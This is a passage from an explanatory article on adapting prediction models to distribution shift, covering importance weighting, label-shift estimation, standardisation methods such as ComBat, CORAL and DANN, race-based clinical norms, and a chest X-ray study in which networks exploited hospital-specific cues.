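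Reweighting in the opposite direction causes little difficulty. If the analyst samples 10,000 people from a public that follows N(1, 4) and wants a model for athletes who follow N(3, 1), the mean square of the weights is only 2.7, and the sample is about as informative as 3,700 athletes. A wide sample contains many people who resemble the members of a narrow group. Reweighting is hard for a formula developed on professional athletes because few of them resemble the rest of the public.

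### Flattened and truncated weights

One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising each one to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 ignores the weights, and setting it to 1 uses them in full. In the x² example, the weighted athletes follow N(3 − 2λ, 1), so with λ = 0.5 the analyst fits the best line for an imaginary population halfway between the athletes and the public.

| λ | Fitted line | Error on public, unlimited athletes | Error on public, 10,000 athletes | Effective size of 10,000 athletes |
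|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6x − 8 | 34 | 34 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 4x − 3 | 7 | 7 | 3,700 |
| 0.75 | 3x − 1.25 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1,050 |
| 1 | 2x | 2 | 4.5 | 180 |

The errors are mean squared errors, and those for 10,000 athletes come from the large-sample formula, which is rough for the full weights. The middle column shows the bias from flattening, which adding more athletes does not remove. With 10,000 athletes, λ = 0.75 still has a lower error than the full weights, because it adds a little bias but makes the estimate much more stable. This is the intermediate case that Shimodaira described.

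Another remedy is truncation, which caps the weights. In the example, a cap of 10 would lower the weight of every athlete with x below about 0.85. In the public, 44% of people have x in this range, but the athletes in it would receive only 22% of the total weight, so the fitted line would mostly suit the fitter part of the public. For one family of flexible regression methods, Ma and colleagues proved in 2023 that truncated weights are about as good as any method can be when the mean square of the weights is finite. Their guarantee does not cover the N(1, 4) case, where the mean square is infinite.

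### Estimating the ratio

In practice nobody knows p(x) and q(x), so the analyst has to estimate the weights from a sample of inputs from each population, which doesn't require outcomes. Estimating each distribution separately and dividing can be unreliable, because a distribution is difficult to estimate when there are many input variables, and small errors in p(x) become large errors in the ratio wherever p(x) is close to zero.

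Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2007, avoids estimating the distributions. It weights the training examples to match the deployment sample on the averages of a very large set of functions of the inputs, which capture curves and interactions as well as simple means. The analyst has to choose how finely the functions distinguish between similar people. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues point out that the method gives weights only for the people in the training sample, so the analyst cannot check this choice on held-out data.

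Their own method is called KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure. It writes the weight as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on people from the deployment sample:

w(x) = α₁K(x, c₁) + α₂K(x, c₂) + …

Here each c is a person's inputs, K is large when x is close to c, and no α may be negative. KLIEP chooses the α's to maximise the sum of log w(x) over the deployment sample, subject to the weights averaging 1 over the training sample. Without that condition, the sum could grow without limit. A computer can reliably find the single best solution. To choose the width of the bumps, the analyst holds out some of the deployment inputs and picks the width that gives the highest average log w(x) on them. No training examples need to be held out. In simulations, Sugiyama and colleagues found that KLIEP tended to estimate the weights better than existing methods, though they had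 developed KLIEP themselves.

The analyst can also train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If c(x) is the estimated probability that a person with inputs x came from the deployment sample, then

w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] × (training sample size / deployment sample size)

With samples of equal size, a person at x = 1 in the x² example has an 88% chance of being from the public, so the weight is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, as before. In this example log w(x) is the straight line 4 − 2x, so logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, has exactly the right form. If the two variances differed, the regression would also need an x² term.

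All these methods give the largest weights to people who are rare in the training sample. Accuracy matters most for these weights, but the analyst has few training inputs from which to estimate how rare such people are.

### Weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation divides the training sample into parts, fits the model to all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out person's error by q(x)/p(x) before averaging. They prove that if the analyst leaves out one person at a time, the expected result is the deployment error of a model trained on n − 1 people. The proof holds for any model and any measure of error, as long as the true ratio is known and P(Y|X) stays the same.

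They tested this on a wavy curve, with 150 noisy training examples whose inputs came from N(1, 0.5²) and a deployment population with inputs from N(2, 0.25²). They fitted a straight line, which was the wrong form for the curve, and chose the exponent λ by cross-validation. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average error on the deployment population was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose λ and 0.077 when the weighted version did. The best choice in hindsight gave 0.069. Estimating the two distributions from data made the errors only slightly larger.

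The test was favourable in one respect, since the deployment population was narrower than the training population. The athletes' line is a harder case. Ordinary cross-validation would give its error as 2, and the weighted version would give 34 on average, which is correct. But with 10,000 athletes the standard error of that estimate is also about 34. Most samples would contain too few athletes with low x, so an analyst with only one sample would usually get an estimate that is too low.

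### Label shift and the canoe-sprint model

Label shift reverses the roles of features and outcome in covariate shift, so the importance weight, q(y)/p(y), depends only on a person's outcome. With two possible outcomes there are only two weights, and a weight can be very large only if its outcome is rare in training and much more common in deployment. If a model's probabilities are already well calibrated, the analyst can multiply everyone's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old instead of refitting the model, as in the pneumonia example.

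In *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes*, Saal, Teunissen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 729 young canoeists whom a German training centre assessed between 1992 and 2019. The model predicts from body size, fitness and race times whether a canoeist will reach international level as an adult. In the training data, 59 of the 729 (8%) reached that level. In the three groups on which they later tested the model, from 2021 to 2023, the rates were 23.8%, 20.5% and 23.7%.

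Suppose that this was pure label shift and that the model gave a young canoeist a calibrated probability of 0.20. The old odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. With a new rate of 24%, the correction is

0.25 × (0.24/0.76) / (0.08/0.92) = 0.91

which is a probability of 0.48. The weights are 3 for future internationals and 0.83 for the rest. Their mean square is only 1.35, so if the analyst refitted the model with these weights, the 729 canoeists would still count as about 540.

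The actual model's outputs would need more care, because Saal and colleagues repeated some of the international athletes during training to balance the two classes, and did not calibrate the probabilities they used on the later groups. The rate in the formula must be the rate in the data the model was fitted to, including any repeats. If the software had counted each international athlete six times, for example, that rate would be 35%, and the same output of 0.20 would fall to 0.13 instead of rising to 0.48.

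### Estimating the new rate without outcomes

A talent scout in 2021 could not know how many of that year's canoeists would reach international level. Under label shift, the scout could still estimate the proportion from the model's predictions. Let the hit rate be the share of future internationals whom the model flags, and the false-alarm rate the share of the others whom it flags. Neither rate changes under label shift, because both depend only on P(X|Y). It follows that

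new rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Lipton and colleagues generalise this to any number of classes and call it black box shift estimation. They tabulate how often the model predicts each class for members of each true class, then solve linear equations for the weights q(y)/p(y). Every class in the deployment population must occur in training, and the model's predictions must distinguish the classes. The model need not be accurate or calibrated, but the estimated weights have larger errors when the model distinguishes the classes poorly. Epidemiologists had used the same idea in 1966.

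Saal and colleagues' published results allow a check. In cross-validation on the training data, their model flagged 43 of the 59 future internationals and 180 of the other 670, so the hit rate was 73% and the false-alarm rate 27%. The next table applies the formula to the later groups, with the number flagged in each calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

| Year | Flagged | Estimated rate | Actual rate |
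|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 of 21 | −48% | 23.8% |
| 2022 | 13 of 44 | 6% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | 18 of 38 | 45% | 23.7% |

The errors for 2022 and 2023 could be due to chance, since estimates from such small groups have standard errors of 15 to 18 percentage points. The 2021 error is hard to explain that way, because under label shift, with the actual rate of 23.8%, the model would be expected to flag about 8 of the 21, and the probability of it flagging one or none would be less than one in a thousand.

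So this was not pure label shift, because the later groups also differed from the training group in age, by up to about one SD. A rise of 16 percentage points in the share of future internationals could produce that difference only if future internationals were more than 6 SDs older than the other athletes when tested. Saal and colleagues suggest that the low predictions for 2021 partly reflect that group's younger age and weaker performances, and mention the pandemic as another possible influence. They note that some of the younger athletes may not have reached their peak by 2025, when the outcomes were recorded, so the actual rates are provisional.

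In 2002, Marco Saerens and colleagues proposed another way to estimate the new rate, using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. The analyst starts from the training rate and averages the predicted probabilities over the new population. The analyst then takes that average as the new estimate of the rate, corrects everyone's odds for it, and repeats the process until the estimate stops changing. In the pneumonia example, the first round gives 0.13%, which is also the answer under covariate shift. Further rounds raise the estimate to 5%, the answer under label shift.

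This approach depends on calibrated probabilities. Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Survival analysis under label shift*, report that a 2020 version with a calibration step outperformed black box shift estimation, but that its results depend heavily on how the analyst calibrates. They also give an example in which no method can work. The outcome is a survival time, and the only input gives information about the size of that time's logarithm but not its sign. A population with long survival times and one with short survival times can then have the same distribution of inputs, so the analyst can't tell them apart, however many inputs are collected.

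### Networks that fit every training example

Weighting the training examples changes a model only if reducing the error on some examples increases it on others. A large neural network can often reduce the error on every training example to zero, and the weighted average error is then zero whatever the weights are.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how often a network predicted "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted networks gave a photograph the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same class weights but different random starting points. The 82% figure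 is somewhat higher because it is based on majority votes over nine runs, but the class weights still had little lasting influence.

The cause lies in the way most classifiers measure error. For an example that the network classifies correctly with margin m, the usual loss is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. Multiplying this by a weight w gives

w × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − log w)

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or 5.5. As training continues the margins keep growing, and a fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a formal theory of this. For data that a straight boundary can separate, they showed that training ends at the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, regardless of the weights.

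Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the problem is the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the exponential loss with one that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. A weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, which still matters however large the margins become. On two sets of photographs, their weighted loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss. However, in their theoretical analysis, the weights that work well are the cubes of the usual ratios. With those weights, the weighted average that the network minimises no longer estimates its error in deployment, so the original justification for weighting does not apply.

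Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, were more pessimistic. They showed that for a broad class of reweighting methods, including those that change the weights during training, large networks end up close to those from ordinary training. Adding a small penalty on the network's parameters does not help if the network still fits nearly all the training data. Byrd and Lipton did find that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the difference between the populations. Stopping early, a common practice, has the same drawback because the effect depends on when training stops. In Byrd and Lipton's test of BERT, a language model, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while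 practitioners usually stop after three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes later methods that learn the weights along with the network, but this does not in itself resolve the problem Zhai and colleagues found.

None of this affects a metabolic-rate equation with four coefficients fitted to 50 athletes, because it cannot fit them all exactly. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class changed a large network's predictions when weighting did not, and they suggest removal as an alternative if the training set is big enough. The x² example would need a very big one, because an analyst who removed athletes at random until the mix matched the public's down to x = 0 would keep about 170 of the 10,000.

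## Standardising when the shape holds and the mean and variance differ

Reweighting changes how much each person in the sample counts but leaves the measurements alone, so it can't help with people unlike anyone in the sample. Standardising changes the measurements instead. The analyst moves and stretches the deployment population's inputs until their mean and spread match the training population's, and then applies the old model. For one input the conversion is

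x′ = training mean + (training SD / deployment SD) × (x − deployment mean)

which gives each person the value that has the same z-score in the training population. McCarter (2022), in *Towards Backwards-Compatible Data with Confounded Domain Adaptation*, describes this formula as the optimal transport map between two normal curves, which means that it turns one curve into the other while moving the values as little as possible.

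The case for standardising is strongest when the difference comes from instruments. A scale that hasn't been zeroed adds a constant to every reading, and a badly calibrated sensor multiplies every reading by a constant, so the readings from two such devices are shifted and scaled copies of each other. In McCarter's example, a hospital uses models that predict seizures and depression from EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. A new version of the EEG machine produces shifted readings. The models may belong to other organisations, or regulators may forbid changes to them, so the hospital converts the new readings to the old format.

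Standardising also needs little data. It doesn't require outcomes from the deployment population, and the two ranges don't have to overlap. A sample of 100 people gives the mean with a standard error of 0.1 SD, whereas reweighting 10,000 athletes in the earlier x² example was only as precise as sampling 180 members of the public.

### Lighter people or a faulty scale

Suppose that everyone uses 20 kcal a day at rest for each kilogram of body weight, and that a model fitted to athletes has learned this correctly. The athletes weigh 90 kg on average. A gym's members average 75 kg on the gym's scale. Standardising converts a reading of 75 kg to 90 kg, so the model predicts 1,800 kcal for the average member. Whether that is right depends on why the readings are lower:

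| Reason for the average reading of 75 kg | True average weight | Correct rate | Prediction without standardising | Prediction with standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members are 15 kg lighter | 75 kg | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Scale reads 15 kg too low | 90 kg | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Members are 10 kg lighter and scale reads 5 kg too low | 80 kg | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,800 |

The readings are the same in all three rows, so you can't tell the cases apart by analysing them, but you could by putting a known weight on the scale. In the last row, standardising does more harm than good because more of the gap is real than is due to the scale.

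If the spreads differ, the error also varies between people. In the first row, if the athletes' SD is 10 kg and the members' is 15 kg, standardising overestimates by 400 kcal for a member who weighs 60 kg and by 100 kcal for one who weighs 105 kg.

Standardising is also right when the outcome depends on a person's rank within their own population, as when "tall" means being in the tallest tenth. So an analyst should standardise to remove differences in measurement and differences in inputs whose effect depends on rank, but keep real differences that affect the outcome.

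### The tail of a bell curve

Athletes often come from one end of the public's distribution, and the tail of a normal distribution is not itself normal. If a sport admits only people more than 2 SDs above the public's mean on some normally distributed trait, the athletes' mean is about 2.37 public SDs above the public's mean, and their SD is about 0.34 times the public's. Their distribution is highest at the cut-off and falls away to the right. Its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a normal distribution, is about 1.5.

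A normal curve with the athletes' mean and SD would put 13% of them below the cut-off, but no athlete is below it. It would also put fewer than one in a million of them more than 4 of the public's SDs above the public's mean, while the true share is about one in 720. Standardising the public to match these athletes therefore gives 13% of the public a value that no athlete has. The model has to extrapolate for those people, which is one of the problems standardising was supposed to avoid.

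Matching percentiles instead of z-scores doesn't require the two distributions to have the same shape. Each person receives the athletes' value at the same percentile. But it also assumes that only rank matters, so it makes the same 300 kcal error when the gym's members really are lighter.

Real selection usually involves more than a single cut-off. A cut-off always narrows a normal distribution, yet the basketball players in the earlier illustration vary more in height than men in general. Teams look for different heights in different positions, just as NFL teams look for different body masses. An analyst can check for differences in shape by comparing histograms of the z-scores in the two populations. A good match doesn't justify standardising, though, because the weights of the athletes and the gym's members could have exactly the same shape and standardising them would still be wrong.

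### When the outcome rate changes as well

If an illness becomes more common, patients' average readings rise even when the instruments stay the same. Plain standardising removes this rise along with any measurement error.

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), by Kun Zhang and colleagues, tries to separate the two. It covers label shift as well as cases where P(X|Y) changes in a restricted way, with or without a change in P(Y). In the location-scale version, the restriction is that for people with outcome y,

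X in deployment has the same distribution as a(y) + b(y) × X in training

The method searches for outcome rates, shifts a and stretches b that make the training inputs resemble the deployment inputs, comparing the two sets as kernel mean matching does. It then reweights and converts the training examples and fits the model to them.

For example, a blood marker might average 10 units in healthy patients and 16 in ill ones, with an SD of 1 in each group. In the training population, 20% of patients are ill, and the model uses a cut-off of 13. The deployment hospital's analyser reads 2 units too high, and 40% of its patients are ill. The hospital's readings therefore peak at 12 and 18, and their mean is 14.4 instead of 11.2. The analyser accounts for 2 units of this 3.2-unit difference, and the higher proportion of ill patients accounts for the other 1.2.

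| Conversion | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost none | 16% |
| Match the overall mean and SD | 7% | almost none |
| Subtract 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If both groups have shifted by the same amount, the positions of the two peaks give the shift and their sizes give the new rate of illness. But if the groups may shift by different amounts, the same histogram could also arise with the healthy patients at 18, the ill ones at 12, and 60% of patients ill. The answer is unique only if one group's distribution cannot be moved and stretched to match the other's, and any normal curve can be moved and stretched to match any other. Choosing the smallest shifts gives the right answer here, but this is a further assumption. It would help little if the groups were 1 unit apart instead of 6, because the peaks would merge and a rise in illness would look much like a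 shift in the readings.

In McCarter's example, the first recordings from the new EEG machine come mostly from people without seizures, so aligning all the recordings would remove part of the difference that the seizure model relies on. His method, ConDo, also uses each person's seizure status. It compares people with the same status and looks for the conversion that makes their recordings match. The hospital needs the status only while it learns the conversion, so it can convert recordings from later patients whose status it wants to predict. However, ConDo depends on the hospital having recorded every real difference that matters between the two groups.

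### Several sites and ComBat

Researchers who pool medical data from many sites often use ComBat, which Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2007 for measurements of gene activity and others later adapted to brain scans. For each measurement it assumes

reading = average + effects of age, sex and so on + site's shift + site's stretch × individual variation

ComBat estimates each site's shift and stretch, removes them, and keeps the effects of the recorded variables. A site with 15 patients gives poor estimates for any single gene, so ComBat pulls each gene's estimates towards the site's average over all genes. This makes sense if a laboratory that reads one gene too high tends to read others too high.

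ComBat's main advantage over z-scoring within each site is that it keeps the effects of recorded variables. Suppose grey-matter volume falls by 2 ml a year, and two sites have average ages of 40 and 60 and average readings of 700 ml and 630 ml. If the analyst includes age, ComBat attributes 40 ml of the gap to age and removes only the other 30 ml. Without age, it would remove all 70 ml, and the average 60-year-old would appear to have as much grey matter as the average 40-year-old.

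Even the 30 ml may not come from the scanner, because the second site's patients could be less healthy in ways that nobody recorded. If one site scanned only patients with a disease and the other only healthy volunteers, no calculation could separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner. McCarter calls alignment "dangerous" when datasets also differ in something researchers want to study or predict. He also points out that ComBat needs the recorded variables at the time of conversion, so a hospital that wants to predict a new patient's diagnosis cannot use the diagnosis to convert the scan.

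### Matching covariances

Standardising each input separately leaves the correlations between inputs unchanged. CORAL, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2016, matches those too. It converts the training inputs to resemble the deployment inputs, and the analyst then trains the model on the converted data:

x′ = x × C_train^(−1/2) × C_deploy^(1/2)

Here C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how each pair varies together. The first factor removes the training population's correlations, and the second adds the deployment population's.

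*Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations* (Vega and Greiner, 2022) explains that matching means and covariances may still not be enough. If a technician swaps two EEG channels that have the same mean and variance and are uncorrelated with every other channel, the means, variances and correlations stay the same. CORAL therefore changes nothing, and the model treats each channel as the other. More generally, these statistics leave any rotation or reflection of the data undetermined.

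Vega and Greiner's own method first matches the means and covariances, then searches for the rotation that makes the two samples most alike in other respects. The search can stop at a poor solution, so they run it from several starting points. Even the best match can be wrong, because the inputs of the two populations can coincide while the classes are swapped, a problem they call "anti-alignment". The analyst can't detect this from the inputs alone, but can with a few deployment examples whose outcomes are known, by fitting a predictor under each candidate alignment and keeping the one with the lowest error on those examples.

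### Standardising inside a network

Many neural networks standardise their own internal features through a step called batch normalisation:

output = scale × (feature − mean) / SD + offset

During training, a batch normalisation layer uses the mean and SD of the current batch. In normal use, it relies on averages stored from the training population. AdaBN, a 2016 method, replaces these averages with ones calculated on deployment data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This applies the z-score method at every batch normalisation layer.

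Tent, from 2021, also uses the means and SDs of the deployment data. It then adjusts each scale and offset to make the network's predictions more confident by lowering their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, a prediction of 60% has an entropy of 0.67 and a prediction of 99% has an entropy of 0.06. Tent doesn't need the original training data or outcomes from the deployment population. Both methods suit changes such as fog or a camera that takes darker images, which affect the features of all images in a similar way.

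They are riskier when the mix of classes changes. If a hospital standardised the blood marker readings from a ward where every patient was ill, their average would become 11.2, the training population's average, and with a cut-off of 13 the model would miss about three quarters of the patients. Making the model more confident in those predictions would not make them more accurate.

### Adversarial alignment and the Ben-David bound

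The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues (2016) is designed to match the whole distribution of a network's features across the two populations, not just their means and variances. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts. One network turns a person's inputs into features. A second predicts the outcome from those features and is trained on outcomes from the training population. A third, the discriminator, predicts from the features which population the person belongs to. Training adjusts the features to make the outcome predictions better and the discriminator's predictions worse. If no discriminator can do better than chance, the features have the same distribution in both populations.

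The justification comes from a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for models with yes-or-no predictions. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

deployment error ≤ training error + d/2 + λ

The term d measures how far apart the two populations' inputs are. Two models of the chosen type may disagree more often in one population than in the other, and d is twice the largest difference in disagreement rate that any such pair can produce. λ is the smallest sum of the two populations' error rates that any single model of that type can achieve.

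Ben-David and colleagues showed that an analyst can estimate this kind of distance from inputs alone, by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart:

distance = 2 × (1 − the sum of its error rates on the two samples)

A classifier that does no better than chance gives a distance of 0, and a perfect one gives 2. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that DANN follows from the bound, with an outcome predictor that reduces the training error and features that reduce the distance by increasing the discriminator's errors.

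The bound is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting the error. If athletes follow N(3, 1) and the public follows N(1, 1), the best single cut-off for telling them apart is x = 2. It misclassifies 16% of each group, so d is about 1.37 for models that use a cut-off. The bound then allows the deployment error to exceed the training error by 68 percentage points plus λ, even for a cut-off model whose predictions are correct for everyone in both groups.

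λ causes a more serious difficulty. If it is large, no model of the chosen type does well in both populations, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on one of them cannot be expected to produce a good model for the other. Measuring λ requires outcomes from the deployment population, which users of DANN usually don't have, so they assume that it is small.

### How alignment can increase the error

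Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that alignment can make λ large. Their example uses two abstract uniform distributions, but it works equally well with body mass index (BMI), where the healthy range is 18.5 to 25. Suppose BMIs are spread evenly from 16 to 21 in one population and from 22.5 to 27.5 in another. The rule "healthy between 18.5 and 25" makes no errors in either population, so λ is 0.

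The two distributions have the same shape and spread and differ only in their mean, so standardising makes them identical and d is 0. But the healthy people are the upper half of the light population and the lower half of the heavy one. Any rule that uses only standardised BMI is therefore right about a given value in one population and wrong about it in the other. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so λ is 1, and a model that learned the light population perfectly would be wrong about everyone in the heavy one.

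In that example half of each population is healthy, but another problem arises when outcome rates differ. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, any model that uses them predicts the outcome equally often in both. Among the canoeists in the German study, about 8% of the training group and 24% of the 2021 group reached international level. With perfectly aligned features, the error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 16 percentage points, so a model that made no errors in the training group would be wrong about at least 16% of the later one.

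Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

training error + deployment error ≥ ½ × (J_outcomes − J_features)²

J is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound applies when the outcomes differ at least as much as the features do. For the canoeists with perfect alignment, it gives 1.8 percentage points, compared with 16 from the simple count. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always the tightest bound. It is useful because it shows that, for every method of this kind, bringing the features closer together when outcome rates differ raises the lowest total error the method could achieve.

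They also trained DANN to recognise digits in one collection of images and tested it on another, using three collections in which the digits occur at different rates. In all four pairings they tested, accuracy on the test collection rose quickly, in fewer than 10 rounds of training, then gradually fell while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. Their theory predicts this decline, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of it came from the difference in digit rates.

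Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to estimate the new outcome rates with a version of Lipton and colleagues' method, reweight the training classes to match, and only then align the features. They assume that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in both populations, which they call generalised label shift. In their tests, the modified methods did better than the originals, especially when the outcome rates differed greatly. In the BMI example, however, the outcome rates are already equal, so reweighting would change nothing and alignment would still reverse the answers.

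### Harmonising data on sepsis patients

Medical data provide a recent test of whether bringing inputs closer together improves predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, trained a model to predict death in hospital from eight variables, using data from 1,226 intensive-care patients in Boston who had sepsis and signs of heart injury. They tested it on 962 patients from an older database at the same hospital and on 280 patients in Nanjing. The Nanjing patients had more organ failure, with a median SOFA score of 8 compared with 4 in the training group, and breathed faster, at 17 breaths a minute compared with 13.

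To measure the shift in each variable, Wang and colleagues divided its range into ten bands that each held a tenth of the training patients, and calculated the population stability index:

PSI = sum over bands of (p − q) × log(p/q)

where p and q are the shares of training patients and new patients in the band. A band with 10% of the training patients and 30% of the new ones contributes 0.22. By convention, a total above 0.25 is a substantial shift, and both the SOFA score and breathing rate had high values.

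They then harmonised the variables with large shifts, using cut-points from the training data to convert the new patients' values while keeping the patients in roughly the same order. The PSI fell for most variables, but the model became slightly worse at ranking patients by risk. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, fell by 0.003 to 0.023. The predicted probabilities improved, and their mean squared error (the Brier score) fell by up to 0.035.

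The small loss in ranking is expected if most of the difference in organ failure was real, although differences in how the hospitals record data may also have contributed. The evidence on ranking in Nanjing is imprecise because only 67 patients in that group died. The probabilities probably improved because the original model overestimated the risk in Nanjing, where 24% of patients died compared with 35% in the training group, and harmonising lowered its predictions. Harmonising would have lowered the predicted risk of the sickest patients if it made them look less extreme. A fixed formula that lowered nearly all the predicted probabilities, without changing the inputs, improved the Brier score in Nanjing by about as much, from 0.233 to 0.196.

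### Norms for race

Doctors standardise whenever they compare a patient with the average for a group. This is controversial when the groups are races, because people disagree about why the averages differ.

The NFL concussion settlement pays retired players who develop dementia or certain other conditions. Clinicians assessing claims often compared a player's cognitive test scores with those of healthy people of the same age, education and race. Black people in these comparison samples had a lower average score, so a Black player had to score lower than a white player to count as impaired.

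Suppose a test has an SD of 10, healthy white people average 50 and healthy Black people average 45, and impairment means scoring more than 1.5 SDs below the healthy average for one's race. The cut-off is then 35 for white players and 30 for Black players, so a white player who scores 33 counts as impaired and a Black player with the same score does not.

Defenders of race norms argue that the norms prevent false diagnoses. With a single cut-off of 35, the test would wrongly flag 16% of healthy Black people but only 7% of healthy white people. The gap in averages may reflect unequal schooling or unfamiliarity with such tests rather than brain disease, in which case the norms correct for a bias in the test.

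Critics reply that race is a poor stand-in for schooling, and that professional players, most of whom attended college, may differ from the people in the comparison samples. If a Black player once scored 50 and has lost 16 points to injury, a clinician using the norm for Black people would class his score of 34 as healthy, on the assumption that he started lower. Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued over the practice in 2020. In March 2022 a federal judge approved a change that removed race from the norms and let players have earlier tests rescored.

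The same question arises with lung-function tests. A machine measures how much air a person can blow out in one second, and doctors compare the result with a prediction based on age, sex and height. Widely used equations that an international group of researchers published in 2012 also took account of race and predicted lower volumes for Black people. The group later published race-neutral equations, which the American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023.

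Suppose the race-specific equations predict 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and the race-neutral equation predicts 3.7 for both. If the Black man's result is 2.9 litres, that is 85% of the race-specific prediction and 78% of the race-neutral one. With the traditional threshold of 80%, only the race-neutral equation classifies him as impaired. If the white man's result is 3.1 litres, that is 78% of the race-specific prediction and 84% of the race-neutral one, so only the race-specific equation classifies him as impaired.

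People who favour the race-specific equations point out that groups differ on average in body proportions, such as trunk length relative to height. They argue that a race-neutral equation will miss disease in some white people and classify some healthy Black people as ill, who can then lose a job or be refused an operation. Opponents argue that part of the gap comes from pollution, poor nutrition and other effects of poverty. If the norm is lowered to account for this damage, the damage counts as healthy, and people whose lungs are impaired can be denied disability payments.

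Outcomes could help settle the dispute. If people with the same absolute lung volume have the same risk of illness and death whatever their race, the difference between the group averages matters for health and doctors should not subtract it. The race-specific norms are right if risk is instead the same for people at the same z-score within their own group. In 2024 James Diao and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the two kinds of equation predicted respiratory symptoms, new disease and deaths about equally well. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either, though the choice changes the classification of millions of Americans.

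Measuring the suspected cause directly would avoid much of the argument. A doctor can measure a patient's sitting height instead of inferring body proportions from race. Giving football players a cognitive test at the start of their careers would provide each player with his own baseline, so measuring a later decline would not require a group average.

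## Relying on stable causes or training for the worst case

Reweighting and standardising both need at least the inputs from the deployment population. A company that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals doesn't have those data when it fits the model. It could instead look for inputs whose link to the outcome is the same everywhere, on the grounds that causes keep working the same way when correlations change. Or it could minimise the model's error in the training population where it does worst.

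### Pneumonia and the hospital's token

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) show the kind of correlation that can mislead a model. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on held-out patients. They used the Indiana X-rays only to test the pneumonia networks. The table gives each network's AUROC on each set of test patients.

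| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two parts separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

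Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A network also separated Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41% among inpatients and 33% among emergency patients.

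To test whether networks exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on held-out patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on held-out patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

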